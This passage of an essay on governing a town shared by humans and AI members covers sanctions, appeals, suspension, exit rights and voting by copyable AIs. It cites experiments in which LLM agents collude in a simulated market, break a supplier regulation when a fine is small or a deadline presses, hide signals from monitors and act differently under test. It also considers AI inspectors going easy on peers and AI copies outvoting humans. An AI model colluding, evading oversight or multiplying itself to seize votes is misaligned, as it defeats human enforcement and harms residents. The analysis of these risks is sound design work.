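Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a ladder of this kind on AI agents that ran two firms in a simulated market. Each firm decided how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could collude without communicating by each specializing in a different product. The researchers compared a market without rules, one where each agent's prompt banned collusion, and one with a public "governance graph". The graph set out the states a firm could be in, what would move it between them, and any penalty each state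 carried.

Under the graph, a program watched for signs of collusion and responded with a warning, then fines, then a temporary suspension from the market. The fines rose from 35% of a round's profit to 75% and then 100%. A firm could return to good standing by competing normally again. Higher fines can deter collusion even when firms expect to be fined much less often. If a firm earns 100 a round by competing and 130 by colluding, the lowest fine is about 46, so it deters collusion only if the firm expects to pay it at least 66% of the time. The highest fine is 130, so it deters collusion if the firm expects to pay it at least 23% of the time.

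Each arrangement had 90 runs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs. Severe collusion appeared in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with the governance graph. When both firms used GPT-5 Mini, average collusion was higher with the ban than without it.

The threat of penalties was not enough by itself. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, so the agents seem to have learned partly from being fined. They also received a notice of their status every round, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the notices from that of the fines. The researchers measured collusion by much the same signs that the program used to detect it, so firms that colluded more subtly would have looked honest. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to get around fixed thresholds.

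### When a penalty becomes a price

Announcing a penalty can make behaviour worse. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra child care.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found a similar effect in some AI models. They had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, which was $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one.

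With no penalty mentioned, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a certified supplier. When told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it did so only 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, the rate returned to 100%. The deterrence condition fits the last two results, since a $2,400 fine cancels out the saving only if detection is certain, while a $7,200 fine does so if the chance of detection is one in three. The condition doesn't explain why the model complied when no penalty was mentioned. It seems to have treated the rule as a duty until its instructions mentioned a fine.

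GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time, with or without the small fine, while Gemma 4 31B's compliance fell from 100% without it to 48% with it. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would react this way, so the town would have to test its own AI members.

Okamoto and colleagues suggest not telling models the size of a fine if they treat fines as a price. That may suit a company, but members of a town should be able to find out the penalty for a breach in advance. The town could instead avoid penalties too small to deter and publicise the ones it imposes. When the researchers worded the regulation as information rather than as a command and kept the fine small, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. It complied 92% of the time when it was also told that another company had been fined.

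A pressing deadline was harder to counter. Under the same wording and small fine, it pushed every model's compliance to 9% or below. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked brought only Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%. An AI member might therefore ignore the night cap whenever someone said a job was urgent, even if it normally kept to the cap without any threat.

### Punishment by other members

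Members can also punish one another without involving the council, as the baker's customers do when they shop elsewhere. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared how humans and simulated agents respond to this kind of punishment. In groups of four, each player received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and could put some into a common pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group gained from contributions, but each player did best by keeping its own tokens. In one version, players could also spend one token to take three from someone else.

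In earlier experiments with people, average contributions in the final round were 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it. Among the simulated agents, punishment lowered final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more tended to receive more punishment. The largest model tended instead to punish players who contributed little.

One likely reason for the failure is that these agents hardly adjusted their play in response to earlier rounds, so penalties did little to change it. The market agents, which kept notes from round to round, did change their behaviour. Teo tested only Qwen 2.5 models, which date from 2024 and have at most 32 billion parameters, and the program that read their answers counted unclear ones as decisions not to punish. Newer agents may respond better, but the town shouldn't assume that shunning by the neighbours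 will influence an AI member as it does the baker.

### Hearings and appeals

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026) warns of punishment cascades, in which penalties provoke further penalties. It argues that sanctions need institutions that make them understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. A right of appeal serves most of these purposes.

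When breaches are rare, many of the members flagged by even a good detector are innocent. Suppose 11 of the 110 members break the cap one night. A detector that catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag about ten guilty members and five innocent ones. If the town penalised them all without a hearing, one penalty in three would be a mistake.

Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because a member that might be penalised anyway has less reason to comply. If q is the chance that a member who keeps the norm still receives the penalty, the condition becomes

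(p − q)S ≥ g

Suppose a member gains 10 by breaking a norm and has a 20% chance of being caught. A penalty of 50 is enough to deter the violation if innocent members are never punished. If they have a 5% chance of being punished, the penalty has to be about 67. If appeals correct most mistakes and reduce that chance to 1%, about 53 is enough. A fair hearing therefore helps the town as well as the accused, provided that it doesn't let too many guilty members off.

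An appeal also needs evidence. The governance graph kept an unalterable log of the evidence and the rule behind each penalty. With a similar record, the archivist could show that a faulty meter, not its re-indexing, had produced the 20-kilowatt reading.

### Suspension and due process

Suspension needs more safeguards than a fine because it stops a member from doing anything. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon accept suspension much more readily than deletion because suspension takes away an AI's liberty but not its existence.

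One of their legal models is detention before trial, a useful comparison for the town because it lets officials act before anyone has proved the charge, as long as a hearing follows. If someone suspected at three in the morning that the archivist was tampering with the power station, the grid officer could suspend the archivist at once. An independent panel might then have two days to confirm or end the suspension. The archivist would need an advocate, and the panel could run it on an isolated computer to hear its side.

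Alexander and Simon point out that a detained human loses part of their life and has to live through the loss, while a suspended AI can continue from where it stopped. They regard suspension as just a longer version of the pauses computers make between steps all the time. This argument is persuasive for suspensions of a few days. But an AI archivist suspended for twenty years might wake to find its work and everyone it knew gone, and a suspension that never ended would have the same effect as deletion. The town should therefore give every suspension an end date that only the panel can extend.

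They propose periodic or continual safety reviews, possibly by a trusted system such as Scientist AI. This design, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would be highly intelligent but have few lasting goals and few ways of acting on the world. Using it might speed up the reviews, but the town would have to know that it was trustworthy.

Some AIs might get less protection. When it is unclear whether an AI is a person, *Debatable AI Persons* suggests allowing involuntary pauses in many more circumstances than for adult humans, but only through an official process. If the AI merely runs a company, Alexander and Simon see no conflict of rights, because a state can dissolve the companies it creates. But dissolving a company doesn't necessarily stop its software, so the town would still need a way to switch the AI off.

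Suspension is easier to justify because it is mild, but this also makes it a weak deterrent. An AI that doesn't mind waiting loses almost nothing by being suspended. The archivist would lose something, since it couldn't record the town's history while it was off, but for many AI members suspension would mainly be useful for preventing further harm.

### Who can enforce rules against the strongest members

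A panel's ruling has no effect unless someone can enforce it. Alexander and Simon argue that rights could make enforcement easier, because an AI that expects fair treatment has less reason to resist. In their comparison, most security officers would rather detain a cooperative suspect than defuse a minefield in a hailstorm, even though only the suspect has rights. Their argument is plausible for an AI that values its place in the town, but granting rights would not protect against one that expects to do better by resisting.

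Human enforcers can be too slow to stop an AI member and unable to check its evidence. The archivist could finish its job before anyone woke up, then defend itself with ten thousand pages of technical records that no resident could check in a month. But a judge doesn't always have to be as capable as the members it judges. In the reporting experiments, the model that checked the reports had 0.6 billion parameters, while most of the agents it judged had 80 billion. Checking still did better than automatic removal in all 12 combinations. Ye and Steinhardt caution that a sophisticated agent could try to deceive the checker, which they did not test. A very capable AI member would probably try to deceive a human panel too.

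AI enforcers could keep up with the archivist, but several may be little better than one. Suppose each of three AI inspectors misses 20% of breaches. All three will miss the same breach only 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they are copies of one model and make identical mistakes.

They might also side with the AI they are supposed to inspect. In *Institutional AI*, a companion paper to the market experiment with the same main title, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) warn that agents can hide signals to one another in prices, timing or product descriptions that look harmless to a monitor. An AI inspector might go easy on the archivist because it expects the same leniency when it is inspected, even if it has no loyalty to other AIs.

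The experiments suggest that AI agents protect one another when they benefit from it. The two firms in the simulated market gained from collusion and often colluded, while the marketing agents and chatbots gained from removing competitors and readily reported them. The town should therefore try to keep its AI inspectors from sharing interests with the members they inspect. It could rotate them, choose them from rival developers and reward any that exposed a dishonest colleague, though it would also have to penalise false accusations.

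Even partial leniency can undo deterrence. Suppose human inspectors catch 10% of the archivist's breaches, AI inspectors independently catch 40%, and the archivist can lose at most 30 units. If both report everything they find, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 46%, well above the one in three that the town needs. If the AI inspectors report only half of what they find, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, and breaking the cap is again worthwhile for the archivist.

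The town can test its AI inspectors by planting breaches and counting how many they report. The planted breaches would have to look real, because models can behave differently when they recognise a test, as Pierucci and colleagues note. The town can also leave the simplest checks to devices that nobody can persuade. The program that watched the simulated market used no language model and only applied fixed thresholds to public data. The night cap needs only a meter and a clock. AI inspectors would handle evidence too complicated for such devices, and a human panel would decide on serious penalties such as suspension.

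That division of work seems better than relying entirely on either humans or AIs, but it can't deter a member that has too little to lose. If the archivist gains 10 units from a breach and the town can take only 8 from it, even certain detection won't deter it. The town's remaining option is to reduce the gain. A mechanical breaker that limited the archivist to 5 kilowatts would let it exceed the cap by only 2 kilowatts instead of 17. If its gain shrank in proportion, to about 1.2 units, the town would need to catch only 15% of its breaches. This would work only as long as the archivist depended on the town's power supply and couldn't get someone to remove the breaker.

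## Joining by choice and leaving

A member who dislikes the night cap or the penalty for breaking it could leave the town instead of obeying. The town can also defend a harsh rule more easily to members who chose to live under it and could go elsewhere.

### When membership is a choice

Membership is roughly voluntary if the member has a real alternative, knows the terms and can afford to leave. A member can meet some of these conditions but not others. A baker may know all the town's rules and have a cousin to stay with in the next town, but be unable to afford the move without selling the bakery, which nobody will buy. An AI member could move to another town's computers in an hour, but that town is a real alternative only if it will accept the AI.

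David Hume doubted that most people have much choice about staying in their country. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he asked whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is really free to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who doesn't accept the captain's authority just by staying aboard when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. A resident who can earn a living only in the town is in much the same position. Her staying doesn't justify the town's rules, though there may be other good reasons for them.

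An AI's choice to join is open to doubt because a company can train it to want to join. Suppose a company does this, and the town pays the company when the AI joins. The AI reads the whole charter, turns down two other towns and says yes. It seems to meet all three conditions, but the company that profits from its answer also trained it to want to join. Parents shape what their children want too, but they usually can't make a child want to sign one particular contract.

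The town could check whether the AI's answer depends on the terms. If the AI would accept an allowance of 3 kilowatts, but would accept 1 kilowatt or none just as readily, its consent is not evidence that 3 is fair. The wording of the question also matters. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, asked AI agents to vote on a law that would remove them from a group that could not feed everyone. They approved their own removal 91% of the time when the prompt included a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when it included one about self-interest.

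A very capable AI that wanted to join could probably pass any such test. It would still be worth asking for the AI's consent, since a refusal is a good reason not to admit it. But the town has to judge for itself whether the terms are fair, and should probably ask for the AI's consent again after a year.

### People who moved to the group with punishment

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let people choose whether to join a community whose members could punish each other. The 84 participants played in seven groups of 12 for 30 rounds. In each round, every player joined one of two communities and decided how many of 20 tokens to put into its common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among that community's members. Everyone then got another 20 tokens, which players had to keep in one community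 but could spend on each other in the other. Each token spent either gave another player one token or took three away.

In the first round, only 36.9% of players chose the community with punishment, and they earned 39.2 tokens on average, compared with 44.3 for the others. By the last round, 92.9% had chosen it, and they contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, close to the 52 that full cooperation would bring. The few players outside it contributed 3.2 tokens and earned 41.9.

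Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In five of them, the results met every criterion the researchers had set in advance. The weakest result was in Oxford, where 63.9% of players ended up in the community with punishment and earned only slightly more than those outside it. The early reluctance largely failed to replicate, since more than half the players in every city chose the community with punishment from the start.

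So people will often accept enforcement, and even seek it out, once they can see that it works. But the experiment made choosing unusually easy. Moving was free, and players saw the average results of both communities. Anyone could also go to the punishment-free community, contribute nothing and be sure of at least 40 tokens a round, a guarantee Hume's peasant did not have. The players were also equally powerful, since each had 20 tokens to punish with.

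### The same choice for AI agents

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave AI agents the same choice. Seven agents played 15 rounds, starting each with 20 tokens. They could see what everyone had done in recent rounds, but not who was who, and they could not talk. The prompts gave them no goal. An agent's payoff from the common pot was

πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + α(c₁ + … + c_N) / N

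where e is the 20 tokens it started with, cᵢ is its own contribution, α is the multiplier of 1.6 and N is the number of agents in the community it chose. In the community with sanctions, the second stage then added

20 − (tokens spent on others) + (rewards received) − 3 × (punishments received)

If all seven agents share one community and contribute everything, each earns 32 from the pot and keeps its second 20 tokens, for a total of 52. An agent that contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything earns about 67. If each of the other six then spends just one token on punishing the free rider, it loses 18 and ends up with about 49, less than the 52 it would have earned by contributing.

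The table compares some of the models with the people in the 2006 experiment. The share of people who chose the community with sanctions is from the end of the game. The other figures are averages.

| | Chose sanctions | Mean contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 2006 | 92.9% | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
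| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini differed most. The Llama agents nearly always chose the community with sanctions and contributed almost everything. The o1-mini agents mostly avoided that community, and their contributions fell towards zero. One of them explained that, without enforcement, contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. OpenAI had trained o1-mini to reason at length before answering, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make agents less cooperative.

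Choosing the community with sanctions did not guarantee cooperation, however. The o3-mini agents always joined it but contributed only about half their tokens. Llama's success is also less reassuring than it looks, because its agents rewarded one another and hardly ever punished. This works among seven copies of a cooperative model, but if one selfish agent had joined them, they might have kept rewarding each other while it took its share of the pot.

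The researchers ran these now-old models in early 2025, with only one run each for two of the reasoning models. Nobody seems to have repeated the choice between communities with 2026 models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up, shares two authors with the earlier study. It found that recent models consistently do not cooperate in one-off games, whether or not they reason at length, so the contrast between reasoning models and others may have disappeared.

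*CoopEval* also tested arrangements that bind only the agents that opt in. In one, an agent can hand its decision to a mediator that has announced how it will act. Suppose two agents each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A mediator could promise to cooperate for both agents if both sign up and, if only one does, to defect for that agent. Signing up is then safe, because an agent gets 2 if the other also signs up and otherwise does as well as it would have by defecting. Mediators of this general kind and contracts with payments worked best of the four arrangements tested. The town could likewise have a new rule take effect only once enough members had joined.

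In other 2026 experiments, agents could not choose their community, and the effect of punishment varied. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), Grok 3 contributed in 16% of cases without a manager and in all cases once a manager could punish. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a model being trained on group rewards gave 94–97% of its tokens when punishment was possible. Without punishment, its contributions fell from 81% to 31% partway through training. But in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), the option to punish lowered contributions in four of nine small models. An AI member might therefore have good reason to prefer a town without punishment, depending on its neighbours.

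### Government by exit

Some political theorists would rely on people's freedom to join and leave communities to keep those communities decent. People would move to the communities they liked, and bad ones would empty. Every version of this idea requires some authority above the communities, but they differ on how much that authority must do.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of leaving and complaining in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He noticed that easy exit can protect a bad organisation. Service on the Nigerian railways stayed poor despite competition from lorries, because the customers most likely to complain had switched to the lorries. Similarly, if a council becomes corrupt, the community's AI members could leave the same day, and the residents who can't move would lose their ablest critics. Hirschman's account implies that an authority above the communities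 has to keep members free to leave and also make sure that those who remain can still complain effectively.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick based a political order on the freedom to leave. In his "framework for utopia", people can found any kind of community, including strict or communist ones, as long as nobody has to join or stay. The state above them protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, settles disputes between communities and upholds the right to leave. Nozick added that someone has to make sure children learn about the alternatives.

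Weak members could fare badly under his model. He reasoned that if everyone can freely form new associations, the others will not keep a member who takes more from them than they gain from that member's presence. A capable AI would have many offers, while a resident whose work an AI can do for less might have none.

Chandran Kukathas wants an even smaller central authority. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a free society as a collection of separate communities, each under an authority that its members accept. The central authority keeps the peace between them and doesn't try to make them liberal or fair. Members must be free to leave, but Kukathas thinks they can be free to do so even if they would lose a great deal. He recognises, though, that people who leave need a wider society willing to take them in. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that the people with the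 most reason to leave are often the least able to. Girls in strict patriarchal communities, for example, may get little education and marry young.

The essayist Scott Alexander gives the central authority much more to do in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands, and like-minded groups sail off to found whatever communities they want. Above them is a united government with several jobs:

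- It has the only army, which it uses to stop communities invading one another.
- It stops pollution and other harms that spread between islands, and keeps out broadcasts that a community doesn't want.
- It gives anyone who wants to leave a free ticket, and punishes any community that tries to hold them.
- It regulates how communities bring up children, and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other islands and how to reach them.
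- It taxes people who use a community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.
- It runs a capital that accepts everyone.

Scott Alexander doubts that exit would work as well in practice. Americans can move easily between 50 states with different taxes and laws, yet few do so for political reasons, because property, friends, family and jobs keep them in place. There are also no empty islands left to settle. Both problems would be smaller for an AI, which can copy itself to a new data centre and may have no family. In a mixed society, the threat of leaving would therefore push the town to serve its AI members much more than its human ones.

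### Expulsion as the only penalty

*Dominions*, a proposal for communities that exist in software, goes furthest in replacing punishment with exit. Any agent can create a "Dominion" with its own rules and invite others, who must agree to the rules before entering. A Dominion can't fine or otherwise punish members who break its rules. It can only expel them, and they keep their identity, property and reputation. An underlying layer of shared software tracks identities, checks consent, carries out expulsions and gives each Dominion a fixed share of computing resources. It also isolates Dominions from one another, much as an operating system separates programs, so that they can't attack each other.

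*Dominions* claims that no admissible alternative to its proposal could make one agent better off without making another worse off. This claim depends heavily on the restriction to "admissible" alternatives, which excludes any design that forces agents to accept an outcome or contribute to something they share, such as the town's power station. *Dominions* also leaves out physical scarcity and energy, the main subjects of the town's arguments.

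As the only penalty, expulsion is also too weak for members who can leave easily and too harsh for those who can't, because an expelled member loses the difference between life in the community and its best alternative. If the town catches one breach in five, that loss, like a fine, has to be at least 50 units to deter an overnight job worth 10. An AI member that could do the same work in the next town might lose only 5 units by moving, so even certain expulsion would not deter it. A resident with nowhere else to live might lose 5,000, which is far out of proportion to running a second heater. Expulsion works best on members who would be noticeably worse off elsewhere but could still manage.

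A community could also get around the ban on fines by expelling a member and offering to take it back for 50 units. An AI with other offers could refuse, but the resident would have to pay.

### How AI agents vote on expulsion

If members vote on expulsions, the description of a proposal's effects can matter more than the effects themselves. Rehm had five AI agents share a simulated lake for up to 12 rounds. They wrote laws as short computer programs, tested them and passed them by majority vote. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round. In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable catch fell from 50 units to 28, enough for four agents. Unless the group had savings, it had to remove a member or let one starve.

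The agents often proposed removing someone but rarely voted for it. Laws whose preview named the agent to be removed made up 16.9% of proposals across all versions of the game, but only 1.6% of these laws passed. In the harshest version, one run in 40 reached the end without anyone starving.

Rehm then took one removal law and changed when it would take effect. When the law removed a named agent immediately, 8% of votes favoured it. When it would remove an agent only in a later round, and the ballot named nobody, support rose to 55%. When voters saw the law's full code, 35% voted for the delayed version and 4% for the immediate one. Of those voting on the delayed version with the code visible, 80% mentioned the removal in their explanations, so a failure to notice it doesn't fully explain the higher support.

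They also responded more to procedure than to the fate of the agent being removed. Their support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when they were told that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a warning, none of which the proposed law provided. It fell by 10 points when they were told that the agent would not survive.

These results come from groups of five agents running on eight mostly small or mid-sized models, so they may not hold for larger groups or stronger models. They still suggest a precaution for laws that expel "the heaviest user in any future shortage." Such a law might pass easily in June and then remove the archivist, or a resident on a home dialysis machine, during a shortage in January. The town could require any such proposal to list the members it would remove if a shortage happened today.

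Starting the group with a reserve of 100 units in a common treasury worked even better. The agents almost stopped proposing removals, and 11 of the 40 runs reached the end without starvation, ten of them with all five agents still in the group. Agents that reasoned at length before acting also succeeded in 11 runs, but always by removing members.

### What a departing AI may take

A resident who moves away takes her belongings and her memories. *Dominions* would let a departing AI keep its property too, but an AI's weights and memory are partly property and partly the AI itself.

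**Weights.** Leaving would mean little to the archivist if it could not take its weights. If a developer owns them, it may refuse for fear that a competitor will copy them, but it could instead let the archivist move in encrypted form to a trusted host. The town might also want to be repaid for training the archivist. Nozick raised the same problem about someone whose community paid for their education on the understanding that they would stay and use it. If the town paid 1,200 units for an upgrade and the archivist agreed to work for 12 years in return, it would owe 300 units on leaving after nine. Such a debt can apply only to later upgrades, since the archivist could not have agreed to anything before its original training. The debt must also be small enough for the archivist to pay off, or it is not free to leave.

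**Memory.** The archivist remembers thirty years of tax disputes and medical certificates word for word, most of which a human clerk would have forgotten. The town could keep the official records, delete the archivist's copies of private files and let it keep its own notes and experiences. Some private facts will be hard to separate from those notes and experiences, so the archivist would also have to promise confidentiality. Since a town can do little to punish someone who has left, it could back that promise by holding a deposit from the archivist for a few years.

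**Computing power.** The archivist should be able to take or sell any machines it bought with its own earnings, but its 3 kilowatts at night come with membership, as a resident's vote does, and end when membership ends.

**Copies.** If one copy of the archivist leaves and another stays, the archivist could enjoy the benefits of both towns while claiming to have left one. A simple rule is that all copies leave together, and any copy that wants to stay applies as a new member. The town must follow the rule too. If it restarted an old backup after the archivist left, the archivist would, in a sense, still be working there without having agreed to it. The town should therefore delete its backups, or seal them if a court needs them as evidence.

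Leaving suddenly can do as much harm as taking too much. If AI members run the town's power station and all leave within a minute, residents could freeze before anyone learns the controls. A notice period of, say, 90 days would be a modest limit on exit, and many human employees accept something similar. It would be hard to enforce against a member that has already copied itself elsewhere, so the town should also keep people who can run the station.

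### Harms that cross borders

A group that leaves a community can still affect the people it left. If the AI members founded their own town upstream, they might take most of the river's water to cool their computers. Software isolation of the kind in *Dominions* could stop them from hacking the old town but would not restore its water. They could also send each resident of the old town thousands of persuasive messages. In the archipelago, the united government would stop both the water use and the messages, with its army if necessary.

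That government would have to be stronger than any community below it, which is easy to assume in a story with a wizard. If some communities consist of very capable AIs, the government would need comparable abilities. It would then be the most dangerous body in the system, and nobody could escape its authority by moving to another island.

### Children and new AIs

A child doesn't choose the town she is born in. The seven-year-old girl can't leave by herself, and her parents might never tell her that other towns exist. A visiting teacher and a safe place to ask for help, as in the archipelago, would give her some chance of leaving later. Okin's objection suggests that she would also need an education useful in other towns.

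A new AI is harder to protect in this way. A community could train it to find the idea of leaving repugnant, so that it would understand the teacher's lesson and still choose to stay. The central authority would have to examine the training itself, and perhaps ban training meant to stop an AI from leaving. But a town also has good reasons to want loyal members, and developers routinely train AIs to stay where their operators put them, so an inspector would have trouble telling training that encourages loyalty from training that holds an AI captive.

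### People with nowhere to go

Suppose the town has grown to 400 AI members and still has 100 human ones. The AI members own the power station, the workshops and nearly all the land, and every nearby town is in the same position. The residents are free to leave at any time, but they can't grow food or earn a wage anywhere else.

In Scott Alexander's archipelago, being able to leave protects the weak because the strong need them. He expects oppressive factory owners to give way once their workers start leaving for a factory down the road. If AIs do all the work, the owners may be glad to see the workers go. Hirschman had already noted that Latin American rulers often encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

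Nozick's own theory contains a limit that might help the residents. He held that people may not acquire property in a way that leaves others worse off than if nobody had owned it. The owner of the only water hole left in a desert therefore can't charge whatever he likes. The AI members' hold on the power station looks similar, but without owners there would be no power station. Under Nozick's comparison, the residents might therefore be entitled only to land to farm and wood to burn.

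A more generous arrangement would give each member a share of the station. Members could not sell their shares and could cash them in only on leaving. When the town had 110 members and the station was worth 11,000 units, each share would have been worth 100 units, so any resident could have afforded to leave if moving cost 60. Without the ban on selling, residents short of money would sell their shares to the AI members one by one. If all 100 residents left together, their shares would be worth 10,000 units. The town could not pay that without selling the station, but it could let them take electricity instead, up to 300 of the 330 kilowatts.

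This works only if the town sets it up before the AI members own everything. The residents would also need somewhere to live. A capital that accepts everyone could take them in, but it would need land and power of its own, and the central authority would have to get them from communities of AIs that might not want to give them up.

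## Counting votes when some members can be copied

Members who stay in the town can still try to change its rules, usually by voting. One vote each works well enough for humans because people can't copy themselves and a new voter takes eighteen years to grow up, but an AI member can start another instance of itself in seconds.

Suppose every running instance gets a vote, and the town begins with 100 human votes and 10 AI votes. If the AI members start 91 new instances, they have 101 votes to the humans' 100. A single AI member running 110 instances could outvote the other 109 members, humans and AIs together, on every ordinary motion. Requiring a larger majority only means that it needs more copies. Repealing the winter heating rule takes three quarters of the votes, which the same AI would have with 327 instances.

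The extra copies would only need to run while the council counted the votes. Each AI member would also have a reason to copy itself before another did, so a budget vote could become a contest over who could afford the most computers.

Companies run by AI raise the same problem. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes an estimate that, in some places, forming a company takes as little as an hour and seventy dollars. Copying the algorithm that runs the company may be just as easy, and each copied company is a separate legal person. If the town let such companies vote, forming 109 more at that price would cost $7,630.

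### Copies and mass-produced voters

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe a conflict between principles that many people accept, at least one of which must be limited or abandoned. If digital minds have the same moral status as humans and everyone has an equal vote, a large enough population of them is entitled to political control, including over welfare payments and property law. If they are also free to reproduce, they could reach that size well within a human lifetime.

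One way to judge a restriction on AIs is to ask whether people would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would probably limit births, perhaps with quotas or by making parents put up money for each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", perhaps by making people share their vote with their copies.

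*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) extends the problem to any minds that someone can mass-produce to support a cause. It concludes that society must either modify the one-person-one-vote principle or regulate the creation of such minds. A developer could train 91 AIs with different names, memories and styles that all favour its position on the town budget. None would be a copy of another, so a rule about copies would not apply to them.

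### Five ways to change the count

Suppose one AI member runs 110 instances and nobody else makes copies. The table shows what that member would control under one vote per instance and under five alternatives. Where AI members share votes or have their own chamber, each instance counts equally.

| Rule | What the AI with 110 instances controls |
|---|---|
| One vote per instance | 110 of 219 votes, a majority |
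| One vote per lineage | 1 of 110 votes |
| Ten votes for all AI instances together | About 9.2 of 110 votes |
| One-year wait before a copy can vote | 1 of 110 votes this year, 110 of 219 next year |
| Human and AI chambers that must both agree | The AI chamber, and so a veto |
| Votes only for humans | No votes |

A lineage is an AI member together with all its copies. If a lineage has 11 instances, each could cast an eleventh of a vote. If six favour a motion and five oppose it, the motion gains a net eleventh of a vote. The instances could instead cast the whole vote for the majority's side, but this would hide their disagreement.

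The town has to decide where a lineage begins. If it begins when an AI registers, the ten AI members have ten votes, about 9% of the total. But if all ten use the same weights and the town traces lineages back to the model, they share one vote, about 1%. Starting at registration is more workable, but it relies on the town's checks against duplicate registrations. An AI could evade these checks by retraining a copy until it no longer resembled the original and putting it forward as a new applicant. Mergers need a rule too, because if two members could merge and keep both votes, a rich AI could collect votes by paying others to merge with it.

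A fixed share of votes for all AI members protects the humans even if the AIs hide their copies, because the AI total never changes. It does not protect the AI members from one another. In the table, one AI gets over 90% of the AI votes by outnumbering the other nine, so the town would still need a lineage rule for dividing the AI votes. The size of the share also becomes hard to justify as the number of AI members grows. Ten votes suit ten members, but 400 members would have a fortieth of a vote each. Even a small share can decide close votes if the AI members vote together. If the humans vote 54 to 46 for a motion, ten AI votes against it defeat it by 56 to 54.

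A waiting period only delays a takeover, and the town would have to decide how to measure the wait. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) imagines AIs that experience a thousand years in a day. If the town measured experienced time, such an AI's copies would complete a one-year wait in under two minutes. If it measured calendar time, an AI could start its copies early and run them as slowly and cheaply as possible until they qualified.

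Licences would let the town limit the number of new voters. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a society might restrict the political power of illegal copies, even if they had the same moral status as everyone else, to reduce the incentive to make them. Enforcing this could mean inspecting private computers. Whoever issued the licences could choose the electorate, and a council with a narrow majority might license only AIs likely to support it. A fixed rule would be safer, such as one new AI voter a year, chosen by lot. If the number of humans stayed at 100, AI members would then need 91 years to reach a majority.

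With two chambers, copies could never pass a law without the humans' agreement, but they could still block one. An AI facing nine others would need only ten instances to control the AI chamber. The chambers could also deadlock, and if last year's budget then continues, the side that did better under it has little reason to compromise. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether humans and artificial persons should share a constitutional order or live as two groups with separate principles of justice. Two chambers fall somewhere between these options. Complete separation would be difficult for members who depend on the same power station.

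Giving votes only to humans removes the direct reward for copying. The town would have to check that each voter was a real human with only one vote. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) sets this requirement for digital democracy in general, and also requires that nobody can buy additional effective voting power. The second requirement is harder to ensure, because an AI with 110 instances and no vote could still talk privately with every resident on the night before the poll.

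### When copies become separate voters

Sharing one vote makes sense for instances that start in the morning and merge that night, but less sense for copies that stay apart. Schwitzgebel describes an AI that is one individual on Monday, a thousand on Tuesday and one again on Wednesday. On Thursday it divides into a thousand again, and 200 of them go on to lead separate lives. If every copy gets a full vote, the AI can gain votes by dividing before an election. If all the copies share one vote, the 200 have a thousandth of a vote each. Merging again would end their underrepresentation, but it might be like a death sentence for an individual with its own life.

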